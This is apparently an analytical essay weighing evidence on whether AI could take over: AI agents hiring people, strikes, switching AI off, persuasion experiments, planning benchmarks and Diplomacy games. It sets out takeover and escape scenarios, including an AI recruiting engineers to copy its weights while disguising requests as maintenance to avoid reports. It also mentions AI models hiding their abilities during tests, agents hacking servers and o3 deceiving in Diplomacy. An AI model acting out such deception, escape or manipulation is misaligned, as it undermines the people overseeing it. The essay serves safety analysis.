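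Rogers didn't want to advertise the start-up, so he stopped replying. By the next day the agent had sent him ten more messages, some only half an hour apart, and it then emailed him at work. This is a small example of someone refusing to work for an AI. It was easy for Rogers to refuse because he had found out what the job was for, he already had another job, and refusing cost him only $110.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job listings public on 20 February. The median job paid $25. The site showed 37 jobs as completed, but 35 of those had no record of anyone filling the position. About a third of the listings came through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, but one account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, which is hard to do by hand. One agent asked for someone to deliver an item to a particular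 person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body", and 31 people applied.

A larger sample from the end of May suggests that AI agents account for little of the demand. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 779 genuine job listings, of which 676 were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". The 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 account names. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the jobs, and just under half of the listings involved a physical task. The study covers advertisements, so it can't show how many people did the work or got paid.

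These labels come from the users or the site, and nobody has verified them. In February, the site had labelled 300 of Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 listings "human", including all those that arrived through the software channels. Still, the May figures match the account of the founder, Liteplo. He told Pérez Colomé in October that people who run or use agents post most of the listings (*Hire a human*, 2026).

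The agents usually depend on a person as well. Chris Benner, who studies technological change at the University of California, Santa Cruz, told reporters that people give the agents their instructions and money. An AI that earned its own money wouldn't need such a person. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that showed a little more initiative. While helping to run a convention, it noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to bring more.

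Semafor also reports more than 11,000 job advertisements, which probably overstates demand. Mehta and Deshkumar found that a similar figure on the site's front page, 12,049, equalled the number of openings in their 303 listings. A single request for 500 people to follow a social media account counts as 500 openings.

RentAHuman is therefore poor evidence that AI systems can recruit a workforce. AI systems may not be good employers yet, either. Futurism reports that a man who spent two days freeing and filming a lobster for an AI agent said he never received his $270. The agent's handlers said they had sent the money, and that the site "barely works for human users".

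The site is better evidence about the workers. Hundreds of thousands of people have apparently volunteered to take instructions from an AI, which Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with. Signing up is free, and they had no reason to think their employers were hostile, so this doesn't show that they would help with a takeover. But it suggests few people will turn down a job merely because software is offering it.

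Workers may not ask many questions about what a task is for. One listing offered €9 to anyone who would walk slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. Somebody did it, and Pérez Colomé found no explanation of its purpose. The purpose was probably harmless, but the worker had no way to be sure.

A rule could require AI employers to identify themselves. A website could also block them, since the payments go through ordinary cards and bank transfers. For JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer signed up to RentAHuman from Iran and learned during registration that jobs weren't available there. A similar filter could exclude suspicious employers if there were a way to recognise them. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, points out that people can already use AI to hire workers on any website, so a rule for RentAHuman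 alone would leave most of the labour market open to AI employers.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, warns against generalising until someone repeats the measurements on other sites and at other times. That will be hard for now, because YeckehZaare searched two rival sites in May and found only one listing in total.

### Workers who already have software for a boss

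Far more people take instructions from software than have been hired by AI agents. Uber drivers, for example, get their passengers, routes and fares from an app. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company controlled them tightly. According to JURIST, an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026, and France's highest court reversed its earlier position in 2025 after Uber changed its app.

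These rulings affect workers' leverage because employees in many countries have legal protection when they strike, while independent contractors often have much less. An AI that hired everyone as a contractor could stop offering work to anyone who refused a job, and the other contractors might never hear about it.

Software also makes it easier to monitor each worker separately. In YeckehZaare's sample, 31% of listings required proof of identity and 19% involved repeated work or checks on separate occasions. YeckehZaare cites earlier research finding that gig workers under more monitoring reported less trust and more concern about privacy. Distrust might make people more willing to refuse work, but they would still have to find each other to act together.

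Workers who never meet can sometimes share information and act together, at least over ordinary complaints such as unfair treatment. Turkopticon, for example, lets workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online task marketplace, warn each other about bad employers. Those workers can see for themselves whether they were paid, but it is much harder for a driver or a line worker to see whether the system assigning the jobs is planning to take over.

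If an AI needed 20 million of 50 million workers, it wouldn't have to convince everyone that it was safe. It would be enough for 20 million to be unsure, or to think that the strikers were exaggerating. AI systems can already be quite persuasive in writing, but ordinary political disagreement might do more than AI persuasion to keep people working. People who agreed about the danger could still disagree about whether to strike now or wait for better evidence.

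Each striker also gives up a wage, even though one person's decision almost never determines whether a strike of 30 million succeeds. Unions can help by paying strikers, but AI systems that ran the economy would have much more money than any strike fund.

A strike by electricity workers would stop an AI fastest, since an unattended grid would probably fail within days. But homes and hospitals would lose power too, and data centres are more likely than most homes to have their own generators. A strike by chip specialists would harm the public less, but the chips already in data centres could keep working for years. In general, an AI could also endure for a long time the strikes that people could endure longest.

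### Switching AI off

Switching an AI off takes far fewer people than a strike, and in some cases one person with the right access would be enough. The AI's developer can shut it down, the owner of the data centre can cut off the customer running it, and the electricity company can disconnect the building. A government could order any of them to do so.

The shutdown has to reach every important copy, though. Suppose a misaligned AI is running in 20 data centres, each with a different owner who is independently 90% likely to obey an order to switch it off. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Shutting down 19 would still set the AI back seriously, but the last copy might be able to spread again. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

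OpenAI twice paused some of its own work in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company describes a central system that can stop a training or testing job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

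This is good evidence that a leading developer can stop its own models, and that it will sometimes accept a delay to do so despite competition. But these pauses were fairly easy, because they affected training and testing, which no hospital or finance ministry relies on from day to day, and because OpenAI chose when to stop and when to start again.

The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. When OpenAI's agents were hacking into Hugging Face's servers, a faster switch wouldn't have helped anyone notice sooner. Whoever has access to the switch must also be willing to use it. In Kastner's story about OpenBrain, the chief executive needed only a few submissive employees to turn off the company's monitoring. A small group in charge of a halt system could be vulnerable in the same way.

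The decision to switch an AI off gets harder as people come to depend on it. If a finance ministry switched off its budget-drafting AI in the first year, officials who still remembered how to do the job would have a few weeks of extra work. Ten years later, those officials would have left, and switching the system off might delay everyone's pension.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a minister thinks the system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. If switching it off would prevent the disaster and costs $1 billion, the minister should do it. If the cost of switching it off has risen to $100 billion, then by the same reasoning the minister should leave it on, even though the system is no safer. A minister who considered permanent disempowerment far worse than any loss of money would still switch it off, but would have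 to justify the missing pensions to voters who saw no sign of danger.

Paul Christiano's worry about AI "employees" applies here too, but a government could make switching AI off less disruptive by keeping an alternative. Just as hospitals test their backup generators before the power fails, a ministry could run without its AI for one week a year, with officials doing the calculations themselves. This would cost money every year and probably produce a worse budget that week. But if the officials couldn't get through the week, the ministry would find out while it still had time to train them.

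## What experiments show about AI persuasion

An AI would be harder to stop with a strike or an off switch if it could talk people out of using them. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on more than 100,000 people, nearly all of them paid volunteers who took part online.

Most of these experiments use the same design. A volunteer rates a political statement from 0 to 100, spends about ten minutes in a text chat with an AI instructed to argue for it, and then rates it again. Other volunteers chat about something unrelated. If the first group ends up at 62 on average and the second at 50, the AI's effect is 12 points. That average could come from everyone moving 12 points, or from one person in five moving 60 and the rest not moving.

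### AI against expert persuaders

In text chats with strangers, AI systems have been more persuasive than humans, whereas Lee expects an AI to be at a huge disadvantage in winning people over. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which AI systems competed with human persuaders. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human.

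The first three experiments used ten British political questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, elite debaters and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the questions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

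| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a 1,154-person tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

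The coaching gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their old conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

Limiting the AI's length and speed worked much better. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write them, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write, although even the limited version tied with some of the best debaters in the world.

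This may limit what an AI could do in a meeting. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster. An AI can't usefully speak faster than its listener can follow, so its lead might shrink or disappear in a spoken conversation, which Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test. But much of the work of government is done through emails and briefing papers, where an AI could make full use of its speed.

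In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassing team had already raised more than £800,000. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more, an increase over three times as large. (An earlier version of the paper put these figures at 6.4 and 17.2 pence.) However, the canvassers had to work by text, and most experience in their trade comes from talking to people face to face.

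### What makes an AI persuasive

An overlapping team had already looked for the causes in a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025). It tested 19 language models with 76,977 people across 707 political issues.

Model size affected persuasiveness less than many people had feared. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

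To make models more persuasive, the researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would persuade a person most. At every turn, it picked the best of at least 12 drafts. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a strong persuader, whether to promote a view or to argue against one.

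Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. That is mildly reassuring about scenarios in which an AI wins over the allies it needs by tailoring its approach to each one. However, the AI knew only what people had written about the issue and, in some versions, nine facts about them, such as their age and party. An assistant that had read an official's email for three years would know far more.

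Telling models to use facts and evidence helped more than any other technique, making them 27% more persuasive than telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. It also made some models less accurate. With these instructions, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model doing this may run out of reliable ones.

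This finding does not hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave similar instructions to newer models in two American experiments with 19,145 people and found no overall benefit. In the second experiment, the fact-heavy instructions raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from about 17 points to 20 but cut that of GPT-5 from 20 to 11. (These points measure the share of people who took the AI's side, so they aren't comparable with the ratings from 0 to 100.)

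Models from different developers also differed in persuasiveness. With both kinds of instructions combined, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to its side, GPT-5 moved 15.6%, Gemini 3 moved 14.7% and Grok 4 moved 11.8%. The margins of error overlap, but Claude also came first and Grok roughly last in the earlier experiment, which used older Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Even the least persuasive model did better than a real campaign video about immigration, but the video lasted a minute at most and a typical chat ran to seven turns, so the AI had much more of each person's time.

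### Changing minds and changing behaviour

Changing people's opinions would help an AI take over only if people acted on them. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both opinions and actions among 14,779 British adults. The AI tried to get each person to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form.

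Talking to the AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the first, people also gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. These are large effects for a conversation that lasted seven minutes on average.

The researchers then checked whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also got the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions, which combined five models with three sets of instructions, and the second had eight versions with different persuasive strategies. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two effects rose together perfectly, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.18, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

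Of the eight strategies, the fact-heavy one was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the AI mix all the techniques raised them by 23.7 points. People who said they had learned a lot from the conversation changed their opinions more, but how much they said they learned did not predict whether they signed.

This is a serious problem for tests that record only opinions. Suppose a developer trains its model to use fewer facts, and the model's effect on opinions falls by half. The developer might conclude that the model is half as dangerous, when it could be just as good as before at getting people to act. Such a test could also rank two companies' models by danger in the wrong order.

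The evidence for zero correlation is limited because the samples were very small, with 15 versions in one and eight in the other. By a standard approximation, the first result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second with one from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Opinion tests may still help predict behaviour, but nobody should rely on them without evidence that they do.

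The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but it increased signing mostly among those who already had. An AI looking for accomplices might therefore have more success with an engineer who already likes it than with a sceptic it would first have to win over.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) also tested behaviour, this time in shopping. In the experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a free book from a large catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly marked as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When an AI put them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, and when it actively promoted them, 61.2% did. Fewer than a quarter of this last group reported noticing any bias.

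But the participants didn't care much about these books. When the researchers offered them $1 in place of the book they had chosen, well over half took the dollar. The experiment shows that an AI can steer a choice when the person has little reason to resist.

### Warning people

If a misaligned AI tried to recruit an official or engineer, that person might already have been warned about the danger. Whether the warning would help seems to depend on its content.

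Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards its view. People who saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated moved about as much, 13.1 points. That isn't surprising, because at least 98% of the people in every group realised they were talking to an AI. A third group, who saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, moved only 6.3 points.

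So telling people what the AI intended halved its effect on them. It is a little alarming that the effect was still that large, since they had just read that the AI was trying to persuade them and had been instructed not to admit it.

The warning had less effect in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment. When they told people that the AI would promote certain books and labelled each one "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps people resist more when they care about the outcome, since a reader who wants a decent thriller loses little by accepting a sponsored one. If so, warnings might work well on an official whose career is at stake, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

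A misaligned AI wouldn't publish its instructions. Someone else would have to discover what it wanted and convince others, perhaps while the AI was offering its own plausible explanation.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also gives a rough idea of the trend. In July 2026, they tested GPT-5.6 Terra on issues they had picked because people had been easy to persuade about them. Its effect without a warning was still close to the 11.8 points that the newer GPT-4o achieved in the Science study more than a year earlier, even though AI systems had become much better at mathematics and programming in the meantime. The studies used different issues and slightly different measures, but they hint that there may be a limit to how much anyone can change a stranger's opinion in ten minutes.

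### What a takeover would ask of people

In a persuasion scenario, an AI would need much more from people than a signature on a petition. It might need an engineer to copy a model's files to a rented server and say nothing about it for months, or a finance official to remove the last human check on the budget and defend the decision every time a colleague objects. Both would risk their careers and possibly prison. They could ask a lawyer or a friend for advice, and other people would be telling them not to do it.

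No experiment has tested anything close to this. Most participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to sit through a conversation, so the results can't show how many people would start one or stay in it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of attention may be hard to get outside a paid survey. Someone at work who finds an AI's messages suspicious can close the window.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users can award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. The experiment caused a scandal, but it is a rare source of evidence from unpaid conversations. The accounts posted 1,532 comments and reportedly earned between 6 and 12 deltas each. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) found that the AI claimed a personal identity or experience, such as being a trauma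 counsellor, in 43% of the comments. The accounts changed some minds, but people who post their views on this forum are asking for counterarguments, and the experiment had no comparison group.

The small stakes are an even bigger limitation. An AI that can persuade someone to give away 21 pence can't necessarily persuade them to risk a prison sentence. Most people will do a small favour for a stranger who asks nicely, but almost none will commit a crime for one. The experiments can't show where an AI's influence ends between these two extremes.

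The effects also fade. In the Science study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people who had talked to AI systems, debaters and canvassers, five to ten months after most of the conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was the AI's effect on donations. An AI that needed an accomplice to stay loyal for a year would have to keep persuading that person.

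An AI adviser might well be able to shift an official's views further than these experiments suggest, because it would talk to the official every day, whereas most of the experiments measured a single conversation on each subject. If ten conversations each had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and the effects added up, the official would move 19 points. If each conversation only renewed the effect of the previous one, the total would never rise much above 13. Data on repeated conversations are only starting to appear. The dataset *Talk2AI* (2026) covers 770 Italian adults who talked to AI systems in four rounds. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts in moral judgement lasted at least two weeks, but one of its main comparisons had only 26 people.

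Testing AI persuaders on other AI systems is cheaper and avoids manipulating anyone, but it isn't a good substitute for testing them on people yet. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine automated tests on the same 15 models. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two but last on another. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.25 for the eight tests that gave consistent results.

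Part of the disagreement came from models that scored zero because they refused to manipulate anyone. A low score can therefore mean that a model is bad at manipulation or that it is unwilling to try. The difference matters for a misaligned AI, because it might refuse during a test and try later.

### Would small effects be enough?

The more worrying of two reasonable interpretations of these experiments is that an AI doesn't need large average effects, because it can talk to millions of people at once or concentrate on a few who matter.

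An AI that talks to millions of voters could decide a close election. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of voters discuss the election with an AI and that it persuades 2% of them to switch from one candidate to the other. Then 0.4% of all votes switch, and the gap between the two candidates changes by 0.8 percentage points. Many elections are closer than that. But voters can choose someone else next time, so winning one election would fall far short of disempowering them.

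Concentrating on a few people looks more dangerous. Imagine that an AI asks one engineer after another to copy its files. Each has a 2% chance of helping and a 20% chance of reporting the request, and otherwise ignores it. If the AI can keep asking until one or the other happens, its chance of finding a helper before anyone reports it is:

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.20) ≈ 9%

A warning that halved each engineer's chance of helping would cut this to about 5%. But the AI would succeed half the time if it disguised the request as routine maintenance, so that only 2% of engineers reported it. These numbers are invented too, and the persuasion experiments can't provide better ones because they measured how often people went along with an AI, but not how often those who refused would have reported it.

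A more hopeful reading is that other persuaders and ordinary distrust would cancel most of the effect. In nearly all the experiments, only the AI argued its case, whereas a minister hears from civil servants, lobbyists, journalists and rivals, and could ask a second AI to criticise the first one's advice. The Science study makes this use of a second AI more plausible by showing that a persuasive AI is cheap to build. The second AI would help much less if it had the same hidden aims as the first, as Karnofsky fears. People may also become warier with experience, although knowing that they are talking to an AI has not yet made them warier.

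The hopeful reading seems better supported for public opinion, because the effects mostly fade within months and people's attention is hard to get. The UK AI Security Institute noted in December 2025 that there was little evidence of large-scale malicious persuasion using such systems. But for a handful of engineers or officials, the experiments hardly favour either reading, because none has tried to persuade such people to make a large personal sacrifice.

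### An experiment that could decide between them

A better test would take place at work and last for months. Suppose 3,000 staff at grant-making organisations agree to use an AI adviser for half a year while they decide how to spend real money. Each can earn a £2,000 bonus. The adviser usually gives very good advice, but for most of the staff it also has the secret goal of getting them to give up the right to overrule it. Anyone who agrees loses half the bonus, and can take the right back at any time.

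The researchers would randomly divide these staff into four groups. One would get a specific warning about the adviser's goal, one would get a second AI that argued against the first, one would get both, and one would get neither. A fifth group would have an adviser with no secret goal, because some people would give up the right anyway to save themselves trouble.

The main results would be how many people gave up the right, how many reported the adviser, and how many had changed their minds six months after the experiment ended, with opinions as a secondary result. The worrying reading would look much stronger if a noticeable share of people with both a warning and a rival adviser still gave up control and never took it back, while the hopeful reading would look much stronger if that group behaved like the staff whose adviser had no secret goal.

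The experiment has to be large because the important effects might be rare. It would need nearly 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% success rate from a 2% one. The bonuses alone could cost £6 million, which is a lot for a psychology experiment but very little for a large AI company.

Getting informed consent is a harder problem than cost, because researchers would have to tell all participants beforehand that the AI might try to manipulate them. Even the group without a specific warning would then be on its guard. The experiment could show whether an AI can win over suspicious people, but it would probably underestimate how well the same AI could manipulate people who have trusted it for years.

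## What tests show about long-term and strategic planning

An AI that could talk an engineer into copying its files would still need to plan strategically against people who may resist. It would have to choose which engineer to ask and decide what to do if that person told a manager.

AI systems have become very good at finishing long tasks and predicting events, and people who say that AI can plan often point to these abilities. Outmanoeuvring opponents who adapt is a different skill, which even a brilliant programmer or a journalist who predicts every election correctly may lack when dealing with office politics or running for office.

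### Finishing long tasks

The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.

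In METR's original method, the chance p of finishing a task that takes a person t minutes follows this equation:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is higher for a more capable AI, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 0.5, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With invented values of 4.2 for α and 0.6 for β, the 50% horizon is 128 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes. The real figures for GPT-5 were close to these, at 2 hours 17 minutes and 26 minutes.

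A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes. By March 2025, the best models had reached about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

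METR needed the new tasks because models were failing fewer and fewer of the old ones. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that even METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

### From 27 hours to 40

Nobody knows what time horizon would make an AI dangerous, but some people mention 40 hours. In a forum discussion about tracking progress towards AI takeover, a commenter linked that number to METR's report on GPT-5 and called it an initial guess at a warning threshold for two dangers. One is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and the other is "rogue replication", in which AI systems obtain and defend the computers they need to run without human help. The commenter didn't know the exact reasoning, but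 noted that people can't really start a viable company with a plan that takes only about a week of work.

In its later evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger. That is consistent with a threshold of 40 hours, but equally with one of 30 or 100.

On the current trend, the best public models would reach 40 hours very soon:

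log₂(40 / 27) ≈ 0.57 doublings

0.57 × 3.6 months ≈ 2 months

That would be in late January 2027. The starting point is uncertain, though, partly because METR doesn't always know how long a task takes people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks in its previous set, because it had no valid human timings for them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same applies to the new figure, the true horizon could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. Models would reach 40 hours in about six months at the low end, and would already have passed it at the high end.

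An error that large would change the date by only a few months, because horizons are growing so fast. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

But a doubling in task length doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They studied the old tasks, so their results don't show how hard it is to get from 27 hours to 40.

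### Why software is a poor guide to politics

A bigger problem is that 40 hours of programming may have very little in common with 40 hours of politics. METR tests models on clear, self-contained tasks that a computer can score. Automatic scoring also lets developers train AI on similar tasks with reinforcement learning. A politician who tries to weaken a rival may have to wait two years to find out whether it worked, and might never learn why.

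METR has started testing work that is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a normal technology, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. These results cover only two kinds of task, neither of which involves an opponent, but they suggest that models' judgement isn't improving as quickly as their programming.

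Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares such forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. One projection put the 80% time horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this was 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 177 times the horizon in Google's, which would imply actual horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

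That comparison is a little unfair to METR, because the projection converts scores on other benchmarks into time horizons. In earlier models, the 80% horizon was about a quarter or a fifth of the 50% horizon. If that still holds, METR's 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of five to seven hours, still roughly 30 times the OpenAI figure. Impossible or badly explained tasks may account for some of the remaining gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. METR itself has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks.

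An AI working on software can also try again when it fails. If it has a 50% chance of fixing a bug and its attempts are independent, five attempts give it a 97% chance of fixing the bug, and it can test each fix before anybody uses it. GPT-5's results show that the attempts are often not independent. But an AI that tries to blackmail a minister and fails can't undo the attempt. The minister may call the police, and the next official it approaches will be harder to frighten.

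### Predicting events

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest in which people and AI systems give probabilities for coming events and earn points for accuracy. Metaculus's own bots came 37th in summer 2025, 23rd that autumn and 33rd in spring 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Start-ups then built better bots. On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes led the summer contest with 661 points, 40 more than the best human, according to standings published in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). When the contest ended in September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won.

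De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close. He has been working with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a different set of questions.

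Metaculus separately compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer 2026. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good.

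Individual professionals still took the top four places, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question. The best bots are roughly as good as the best people, but the average bot is much worse.

### Why predicting is not steering

In forecasting contests, bots predict things like how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and their predictions don't affect the outcome. Someone who wants to change events needs to know what would happen after each action they might take.

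Suppose an AI correctly estimates that a parliament has a 60% chance of passing a law to restrict it. The AI can't decide from that estimate alone whether to send private messages to undecided members. The messages might cut the chance to 50%, or a member might show them to a newspaper and raise it to 90%. A forecaster can do well by knowing how often such laws pass, but that knowledge won't help the AI much in choosing what to write.

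*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how researchers are trying to test this. They first ask for conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tried this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts there told Alexander they thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters, but they wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person.

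Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a planner. For example, the Democrats might win because the economy is already bad, and it might then stay bad for reasons unrelated to them. A forecaster would be right to expect a bad economy after a Democratic victory, but someone who voted Republican to prevent it could be making a mistake. An AI can partly correct for this by making separate forecasts for many circumstances. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, and forecasting each one would exhaust a person but take an AI little computation. At least one company is trying something like this, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

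Researchers can't rerun history to check the answer, so the institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization. They can load a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. This should show whether AI understands cause and effect in a game with fixed rules, which is much easier than understanding a government.

Forecasts also seem to be least accurate when something new is happening. Alexander points out that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. In a takeover, an AI would have to predict how people react to something they had never faced, so its record on elections and car deliveries might be a poor guide to its accuracy.

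### Opponents who fight back

The board game Diplomacy is a more direct test of strategy. Seven players each command a European power in the years before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them all at once. Players need allies, but no promise is binding, so they have to guess when those allies will betray them.

In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games with 82 people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran two dozen more games and found that Cicero won mainly because it chose better moves, and that it was worse than people at deception and persuasion.

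This weakens Cicero as evidence about politics. Diplomacy has a map and a list of legal moves, and a program can practise it against itself any number of times. There is no such list for dealing with a real government, so an AI would rely less on Cicero's strongest skill and more on its weakest.

Newer language models seem more willing to lie. In 2025, Alex Duffy, writing for the media company Every, had a range of them play Diplomacy against each other, and OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely through deception. It persuaded Claude Opus 4 to join a coalition by offering a four-way draw, which the game didn't allow, and then betrayed it. This took some skill, but Opus 4 was also gullible, since an experienced player would probably have checked the rules.

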